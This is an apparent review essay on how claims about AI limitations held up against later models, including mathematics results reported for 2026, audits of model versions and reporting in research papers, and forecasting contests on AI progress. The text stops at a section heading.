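Bender and Koller used a simpler prompt in an appendix to their octopus paper, asking GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". They concluded from its replies that the problem was beyond GPT-2, and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3 had the same basic design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights. In OpenAI's own tests in 2020, after seeing some worked examples, it got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, but only about 9% of five-digit ones.

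LeCun's best-known example was a prediction about future models, made in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Everyone knows that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the end of that year ChatGPT, which then ran on a text-only model, could correctly answer what happens to the object. Earlier models might also have passed, because LeCun based his prediction on what he thought text contains and there is no recorded failure to compare with ChatGPT's answer.

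### Planning with blocks

PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Arizona State University, has been run on models over a longer period. Its main task is Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers also used. A "mystery" version keeps the same logic but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so that "attack" might mean picking up a block. A model that has only memorised descriptions of block puzzles should do badly on it.

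GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and almost none of the mystery ones. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, who created the tests, reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the mystery ones. When the problems needed 20 to 40 moves, it solved about 24%. In 2025 another group tested newer models on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program, but all the language models did worse when the researchers disguised the names.

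"Language models can't plan" was a reasonable summary of the GPT-4 results, but not of the results from later models. The disguised problems were still harder for the 2025 models, though, even with the same logic. A planning program that uses only the logic would solve both versions equally easily.

### Original mathematics

The claim that language models cannot do original mathematics needs a different kind of retest, because an open problem can be solved for the first time only once. In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems.

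Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, used OpenAI's public model GPT-5.2 Pro in January to solve one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. Price also gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the solution seemed to work.

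In May an OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture of Erdős's, from 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or given a scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

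Then in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √n, or about a million when n is a trillion. Alpöge published the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

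Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, differs only in its signs, and the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. The proofs show that no polynomial number of these operations is enough for the permanent. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum number of operations in Anthropic's version as roughly n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), up to a constant in the exponent, for an n-by-n grid. This exponent grows with n, so the total eventually exceeds any polynomial.

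| Date in 2026 | Result | Model | Public? | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problem 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes | Prompting and repeated checks |
| May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | General-purpose OpenAI model | No | Choosing the problem, checking the proof |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, version not given | Unclear | Months of expert guidance |
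| November | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | Research version of Claude | No | Not described in detail |
| November | Fast method for minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Checking and simplifying |

The last result concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. Aaronson quotes its three human authors, who used a publicly available model and write that AI generated the main ideas entirely. The unit distance and VP ≠ VNP results refute "no AI system can do original mathematics", but a mathematician with only the public models of the day could not have used the systems that produced them. The January and spanning-tree results also refute the narrower claim that no public model can do original mathematics. An unreleased model can later become public. Quanta Magazine reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten mathematical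 advances by an unreleased model called Astra, and OpenAI later offered GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users.

Claims of success also need a scope. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. "AI can solve open Erdős problems" is true of this agent, but it would probably have failed on a problem picked at random from that set. One solved problem is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot solve them, but the claim that it usually can is true only if it solves most of the problems it attempts.

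Marcus, who predicted in 2024 that AI would gain more in mathematics than elsewhere, objects to drawing broad conclusions from the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. His point about human guidance is fair for this proof, which took months of work with an expert, but it applies less well to the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic says that Claude produced that proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report from China's Science and Technology Daily. Marcus's point about checkable answers applies to both results, and neither shows that the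 same models would do well where nothing can check the answer.

### The August attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

A failed attempt from three months earlier shows how quickly an accurate report can become a poor guide to later models. In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a particular line. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says that the company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

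Scientific American covered the story under the headline *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett). That headline is still true because it describes one past event. Anthropic's statement about the techniques may also have been right. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge traces his proof to a different method, developed by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. A reader who took either statement to mean that AI was far from proving the hypothesis would have been wrong by November.

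### Failures that remain

A new model can improve on a test and still fall well short of a full score. Terminal Bench 4.0 tests long, multi-step jobs in which a model types commands into a computer and uses tools. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the shortfall is not limited to OpenAI's models.

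Models that can solve open problems still have trouble explaining their solutions. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no paper with the Riemann proof and later said he couldn't produce anything readable. Wouter van Doorn, who uses AI to work on Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that models are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that his versions of the proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Part of this weakness may be temporary. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week of the announcement, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The shorter version is still code rather than an explanation of the proof.

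Some failures in everyday tasks also remain. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, looked for evidence that an AI agent had organised a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, including the venue, caterers and seating plan. It found none, and regarded the task as clearly out of reach. People would pay for such a service, so its absence is some evidence that agents can't provide it, though less direct evidence than a failed test. Even a child's birthday party for about 20 guests was a doubtful case. Current agents seemed able to do each part of the job, but the blog found no public example of an agent doing all of it. One possible reason is that the setup and cost would be more than a party is worth. If so, the missing example reflects a lack of elicitation rather than ability.

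In the card game Slay the Spire 2, agents with a specially designed scaffold won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. That is well below the level of a top player with 50 hours of practice. The agents may have had less practice, but Planned Obsolescence doubts that more practice would have closed the gap. All these observations come from a single month, August 2026, so they are better evidence about the systems of that time than about how long the failures will last.

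### What separates the two groups

The causes of success differ from case to case, and few of the retests isolate one.

| Earlier failure | What changed before models succeeded |
|---|---|
| Misleading sentences in a paragraph | Pre-training on large amounts of text |
| Winograd schemas | More weights and different training, with a similar architecture |
| Small sums | More than 100 times as many weights, and more text |
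| Block puzzles | Reinforcement learning for long reasoning |
| Riemann hypothesis | Newer models, expert guidance and a proof checker |

Scale was enough, or nearly enough, for some of these. GPT-3 was largely a scaled-up GPT-2, so its success at small sums shows that the basic design did not cause the earlier failure. The block puzzles needed a new kind of training. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has run the comparison that would separate Claude's contribution from those of Alpöge and the tools.

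Sometimes the test setup changes between two rounds of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. MindStudio points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and compared the result with scores from older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may reflect how people use the product, so including it is reasonable, but the difference in scores then reflects the combined effect of the new model and the adapter.

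The political scientist Gautam Mukunda offers a more general explanation in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). He writes that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right and wrong answers. This fits much of the record. A computer can immediately check a proof or a sequence of block moves, and developers can use the result to train the model. Wedding planning has no such automatic check, and it may take weeks to learn that a caterer was a bad choice.

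A fast, clear way to check answers makes a failure easier to remove, so it is a reason to expect progress, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. A run of Slay the Spire 2 ends in a clear win or loss, yet the agents lost every run at the harder setting. The mystery block puzzles are as easy to check as the ordinary ones, but o1-preview solved far fewer of them. Models got better at Winograd schemas and misleading sentences mainly through pre-training, before developers used reinforcement learning on checkable problems at a large scale.

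### Contamination

A later model may also pass a test because its training data contained the questions or answers, which is called contamination. This particularly affects retests because old tests have had years to spread across the web, and people write articles explaining the right answers to questions that models famously got wrong. Developers may also deliberately train a model on published failures. If they fix only the published example, the model will pass the original question and fail a new one of the same type.

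Researchers can check for this in several ways. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems and found only 17, too few to explain a score of 80%. PlanBench's mystery version changes the words in its problems but keeps the logic. Planned Obsolescence chose Slay the Spire 2 partly because far less had been written about it than about the original game. Researchers can also compare dates. The model behind the first ChatGPT had learned mostly from text written before LeCun's interview, so that text is unlikely to have included discussions of his example, though human feedback during later training might have.

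Unsolved problems avoid the usual form of contamination because nobody has published an answer, but some problems that look unsolved have already been solved. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved an Erdős problem, and within hours another user found that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. When a Google DeepMind team tested AI on 700 problems listed as open, it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding a lost proof is useful, but it is not original mathematics. Lost proofs can't explain the case of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

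Contamination can make a success look more general than it is, so a pass on an old public test needs to be confirmed with new questions. But a model that fails a question whose answer has been public for years probably has a real weakness, because it could have passed by memorising the answer.

### Which claims people remember

People tend to remember claims that turned out to be spectacularly wrong. LeCun's "GPT-5000" remark is famous because a much earlier model answered his question. We therefore can't tell from famous cases how often such claims fail. Suppose critics make 100 claims about what AI can't do, and later models refute 40 of them. If people remember 80% of the refuted claims and 10% of the others, they will remember 32 that failed and 6 that held up. They will think 84% of such claims fail, when the true figure is 40%.

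New tests create the opposite bias. Test designers have little reason to include questions that every model can answer, and adversarial test sets exclude them by design. Someone who looks only at new tests will therefore see many failures and few of the abilities that AI has gained.

Choosing the task before anyone knows the result avoids both biases. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis. With earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Nobody could have selected the Riemann hypothesis after the fact, because people had named it as a milestone for AI for decades. It is still only one problem, and mathematics is a field that suits AI.

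Planned Obsolescence published a more varied list in January 2026, with ten tasks in games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. By mid-August AI systems had clearly done two. They had finished a Pokémon game at about the pace of a ten-year-old, and had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Every model had failed the last problem at the previous year's contest. Three tasks were uncertain. One of these was writing a publishable mathematics paper, where AI had done the mathematics but perhaps could not explain it well enough. AI had not done the other five, which included the wedding and a festival-quality short film. Planned Obsolescence adds that it chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

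## Audits of how research papers describe the systems they tested

Most people learn what AI systems can't do from research papers, or from news stories and summaries of those papers, rather than by testing the systems themselves. Several researchers have therefore audited the papers, recording which models each one covers, when and how its authors ran the tests, and how broadly they worded their conclusions. An audit can show how often readers have enough information to work out which systems a claim covers, but it can't establish whether a limitation is real.

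### Bowman on underclaiming

The computer scientist Samuel Bowman made the first systematic case that researchers often state or imply that AI systems are less capable than they are, which he calls underclaiming. His paper appeared at a leading conference on language technology in May 2022, but most of its evidence dates from 2021 or earlier.

He randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pre-trained language models at NAACL, another such conference, in 2021. None of the ten covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018. The median time between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, compared with two at a different conference later that year. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but the absence of any recent model is striking. Newer relatives of BERT, such as DeBERTa, worked with almost the same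 code, so the researchers who studied only BERT could probably have added one without much trouble.

This delay can mislead readers even when every paper is accurate. Someone reviewing the literature on a problem will find the successes of the newest systems next to the weaknesses of much older ones, and the weaknesses may look severe enough to make the successes seem hard to believe. Careless citations also mislead readers. In 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen cited Jia and Liang's 2017 test, which used misleading sentences, as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although newer systems did much better on the same questions.

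Bowman thinks underclaiming wastes effort on problems that no longer exist and could damage researchers' credibility. Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model that suits its purposes but treats some applicants unfairly. If researchers tell the managers that the model doesn't understand language, managers who can see it working may ignore a later, accurate warning about bias. Bowman also argues that underclaiming leaves people unprepared for more capable systems, including ones that could be catastrophically dangerous. He offers no data on how companies or governments respond to such claims.

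Bowman attributes much underclaiming to a well-meant reaction against hype, but academics also understate existing methods in fields without hype. A researcher with a new method benefits if the old ones look bad, and needs an unsolved problem to justify the work. Others copy a conventional citation without checking what the cited paper showed. Some of Bowman's examples fit these explanations better than his. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited Bender and Koller's argument to motivate a new training technique, and someone trying to dampen hype would be unlikely to announce a solution in the same paper. The remedy depends on the motive, because telling researchers to worry less about hype won't stop them from copying old citations.

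Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best one available in the field
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one

His rule deliberately covers only failures. He points out that developers try to keep successes from one generation of models to the next and fix failures. That is a good reason to expect successes to last longer. But a reported success doesn't show whether a cheaper model, or the same model without its tools, could do the task.

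### How far the tested models trail the best ones

Gringras and Salahshoor carried out a far larger audit, *Frontier Lag*, and updated it in September 2026. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026, and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law or education. Because it was impractical for people to read them all, they used a DeepSeek model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and compared its answers with human coding of a sample.

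To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores have a meaning. For each paper they calculated

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper.

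For 12,668 papers, Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate how far the tested model scored below the best one available. The median gap was 10.45 points. In the four pairs of models they used as a reference, a new major generation scored about 12 points higher than the one before it, so the typical paper tested a model most of a generation behind.

The formula needs a test date, but only 877 (18.4%) of the 4,757 papers whose full text yielded usable data gave one. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the tested model's release date if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is close to the typical time between submission and publication. The assumption has a large effect on the gap because the best public model's score rose by about 12.5 points a year, so an earlier test date means a weaker comparison model and a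 smaller gap.

| Assumed time between test and publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption (746 papers that state the date) | 3.52 |

The last row requires no guess, but those 746 papers may not be typical. For example, medical papers are much more likely to give a date than coding papers, and researchers who record the date may take more care over the choice of model. So the audit gives good evidence that papers test models behind the frontier, but the typical gap could be anything from less than a third of a generation to more than a full generation.

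Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model counted as GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of those named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell from 10.45 to 9.01.

The gap between the frontier and the models in papers grew by 4.07 points a year, and by at least 1.83 points a year under every assumed delay from zero to 365 days. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in papers also improved, at roughly two-thirds of that rate.

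*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), a separate audit of medical papers, found a similar pattern in calendar time. By the second quarter of 2026, the newest model family named in a paper was on average 6.08 quarters old at publication, or about a year and a half. If researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of models, the average would have been 10.92 quarters. Researchers switched to newer models, but too slowly to stop the delay from growing.

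### Papers with negative and positive conclusions

Gringras and Salahshoor registered in advance a prediction that papers with negative conclusions would have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. This could happen because critics choose weak models to make AI look bad, or because weaker models fail more often. Across 12,660 papers, allowing for differences between fields, years and journals, the gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers (95% confidence interval from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger), so they did not show that negative papers use weaker models.

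This null result doesn't prove the two groups are the same. The DeepSeek model's labels for negative and positive conclusions agreed with the human coders slightly less often than Gringras and Salahshoor had required beforehand, and random mislabelling would make a real difference look smaller. Still, the 0.20-point difference is much smaller than the roughly 12 points that separate two generations. The delay appears to affect praise and criticism about equally, so discounting only the criticism will not correct for it.

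Nor do the gaps show that any conclusion is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the experiments.

### Conclusions broader than the tests

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a class-level conclusion, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. The DeepSeek model flagged only about 42%, but it missed about a quarter of the class-level conclusions that the human coders identified and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the other abstracts. At those error rates, in a set of 1,000 abstracts, it would flag roughly 396 of the 525 class-level abstracts and 21 of the 475 others, or 42% of the total. The odds of a class-level conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication.

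Some of these conclusions may be justified. The audit counts an abstract that generalises from ten leading models in the same way as one that generalises from GPT-4o mini alone.

Papers often leave out the configuration of the system they tested, so readers can't check which systems a claimed limitation applies to. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts stated whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 gave every setting that applied.

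Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning that combined three problems: a gap of at least 12 points, missing or minimal elicitation, and a class-level conclusion with no human comparison. About 8.9% had all three. If either a class-level conclusion or a missing human comparison was enough to meet the third condition, the figure rose to 36.8%, so the share of "bad" papers depends heavily on the definition.

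Summaries can also drop a paper's careful wording. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, stated broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

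Those figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, but a related problem persists in current ones. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, used 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked whether earlier research had studied these questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% as unstudied. However, its ordinary answers stated this plainly only 8% of the time, and they made related papers sound as if they had established more than they had. All six frontier systems tested had a similar discrepancy, of 30 to 90 percentage points. Zyskind then built a fixed answer from Astra's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, which raised the 8% to 95%. A change of configuration was therefore enough to get most of Astra's correct judgements into its answers.

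### The age of a model and the currency of a claim

Iacono audited a smaller set of 40 papers and similar records that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model each one named was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. One paper appeared three days after a journal accepted it, but its newest model was about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 also lacked recent models; their newest were 455 to 722 days old.

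In 35 of the 40 records, the researchers had tested at least one model family that already had a public successor. Only three teams clearly reran any of their tests on a successor, and a fourth added a late check on a newer model. Only seven gave an identifier precise enough to identify the version. Iacono chose the records by hand to cover many topics and coded them alone with help from a chatbot, so the counts can't be extended to research in general.

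Iacono's more useful contribution is to distinguish a model's age from a claim's currency, which is how well the evidence still supports the claim after models and products have changed. Two conclusions from the same paper can differ in currency. Suppose that, in one paper, GPT-4o mini got 40% of clinical cases right and often ignored laboratory values. A later model might score higher but still ignore laboratory values, and researchers could check this by testing it on a few suitable cases. Iacono therefore recommends updating individual claims instead of treating a whole paper as expired.

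### When the tested model disappears

Rerunning an old test helps to show whether a failure came from the model or from the test, but companies withdraw models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,242 biomedical papers that named at least one of the 50 most used models. Counting each model in each paper separately gave 8,931 mentions. In 42% of mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper was published or was due to retire it within two years of publication. In 2.9% of mentions, the company had already retired the model by the publication date. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that named it were published after the withdrawal.

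Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested whether models extract the same structure from a prompt each time. He accessed eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Another model, from DeepSeek, had returned no successful answers. Sarkar later suspected that his software had stopped waiting too soon, but the service had already retired the model, so he couldn't check. He withdrew his earlier conclusion that the model was inaccessible for structural reasons.

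Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, for work that others must be able to repeat. Sarkar's eight models were open-weight, so downloadable weights don't guarantee that a study can continue. Someone has to store the right version and have hardware that can run it, and the largest of Sarkar's models had 675 billion weights.

Scientists may also be moving between models more quickly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how often researchers used 62 models as tools in their work. For each year later that a model was released, it reached peak use 27% sooner and spent 23% less time above half that peak. Part of this trend could arise because the data end in 2025, so they could not show a model released in 2023 peaking after four years. Trišović reports that the pattern held when she included only models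 above a minimum age. This pattern is compatible with the growing gap that Gringras and Salahshoor found, because researchers can change models faster and still fall behind if the best models improve faster still.

### Reasons to study older and cheaper models

This doesn't mean that researchers should test only the newest and most expensive model. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a dispute over an Oxford study of AI health advice. Volunteers acted out medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and often came away with wrong advice. The journalist Kevin Roose objected that the study covered only these three models, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o by the time the results appeared.

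The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, defends the same study, although he agrees that rankings of obsolete models have little value. Volunteers using a model identified a relevant condition roughly 34% to 54% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 55% to 67% for a group that used other sources such as a search engine. All three models did much better when the researchers typed in the scenario themselves, which suggests that the models had enough medical knowledge and the trouble arose in their conversations with the volunteers. Reiter argues that a weakness shared by several models may be general, and that anyone who says a newer model has overcome it needs to test that. Three models from the same period are still limited evidence about later ones, which might ask patients better questions.

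Cost and access also limit what researchers can test. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that if grants don't pay for access to leading models, independent groups may have to use old or free ones, and the best-equipped tests will come from a few well-funded labs with industry ties. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. A slow independent study of last year's model can therefore be useful even if the company has run faster tests of its own.

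Some work requires an older model. Bowman notes that researchers who want to explain an effect often need the model in which it was first observed, and that careful analysis takes time. The best model may also be the wrong one to test if few people use it. A hospital that has bought a small, cheap model needs to know how that model performs, and a frontier model's score could make it overconfident. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to measure how far the models tested in papers trail the best affordable model, but lacked the historical prices to do so. Their 10.45-point gap is measured from the best public model at any price, so it may be larger than the gap from the models most people use.

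### What researchers could report

Bowman's rule asks for the least, and an author can follow it in a sentence. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers the model, the comparisons, the configuration and the wording of the conclusion. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three core items:

- the exact model version
- whether the claim is about the frontier, about models in use, or about one tier of models
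- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that setting

They estimate that these three items would add about two sentences to most papers. The test date is not one of the three, although its absence forced the 180-day assumption. A separate specification for the same checklist bases rejection on the version and the date instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two.

Iacono recommends dated claims, such as "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z". He also suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance, including the hardest and the most safety-critical, and running them on a successor when an important claim might have changed. This takes much less work than repeating the whole study, but nobody has established how well such a small set predicts the full result.

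In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay similarly proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement, in which the authors say which people and situations they expect a finding to apply to, and why. For an AI study, the equivalent would be a list of the models and configurations the authors expect the result to apply to.

The table applies each proposal to the claim "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", assuming the evidence is a test of GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools.

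| Proposal | What the authors would add | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman's rule | The model was a small one, well below the best available, and nobody chose the cases to trick it | The date, the tools and the reasoning setting |
| VERSIO-AI core items | The exact version, a claim limited to small models, and reasoning off | The date and the tools, which are in the full checklist |
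| Iacono's dated claim | This version, on this date and in this configuration, got 40% right | Whether other models would do better |
| Constraints on generality | We expect similar small models without tools to fail too, but have no evidence about larger ones | The exact version and settings |

Only the last proposal requires authors to commit to claims about systems they did not test. It also makes their reasoning easier to check. If they expect small models to fail because small models store less medical knowledge, then a small model with a good search tool should do better, and another team can test that. The other proposals supply the details that team would need, so a good paper would combine them.

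Researchers don't always follow such standards. Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, audited 159 medical papers in leading journals and found that 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. People who read only the abstract or a chatbot's summary won't see details in the methods section, so the sentence that states a claim needs to include its limits. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their own audit in the second quarter of 2028. They note that showing the checklist caused any improvement would take a separate study.

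## How past forecasts of AI limits turned out

Few research papers contain definite predictions about how later AI systems will perform, but forecasters do make them. Since 2021, several groups have collected written, dated forecasts of AI progress and compared them with the results. Because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, these records include small errors and unremarkable successes as well as the famous mistakes.

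### Steinhardt's contest on mathematics problems

MATH is a set of mathematics competition problems compiled by the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. At least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models. That month Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score on four tests, including MATH, on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the predictions for 2022 with the results.

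| Test | What it covers | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool a model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH result came out on the day the forecast fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the model had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and they gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. The Hypermind forecasters expected a little over 50% by mid-2025, which Steinhardt had found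 surprisingly high. Barnett (2021) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, about the best score by January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

The forecasters made the opposite error about altered images, which were known to fool image models. This weakness lasted somewhat longer than the forecasters expected.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile. Metaculus did slightly better than he did, so some forecasters had corrected their mistake within a year, but the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

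The 69.6% figure depended on which systems the rules allowed. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that let it run code, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether that should count. One reader pointed out that many competition problems become easy for anyone who can write a short script to try every possible answer. The paper that reported the 69.6% also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that method used training data the rules excluded.

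### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

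| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster, since about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3% should happen. Four unlikely events in a row are much stronger evidence of poor forecasting. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so the result is closer to one large misjudgement of the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

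The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend.

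### Todd's review of 18 months

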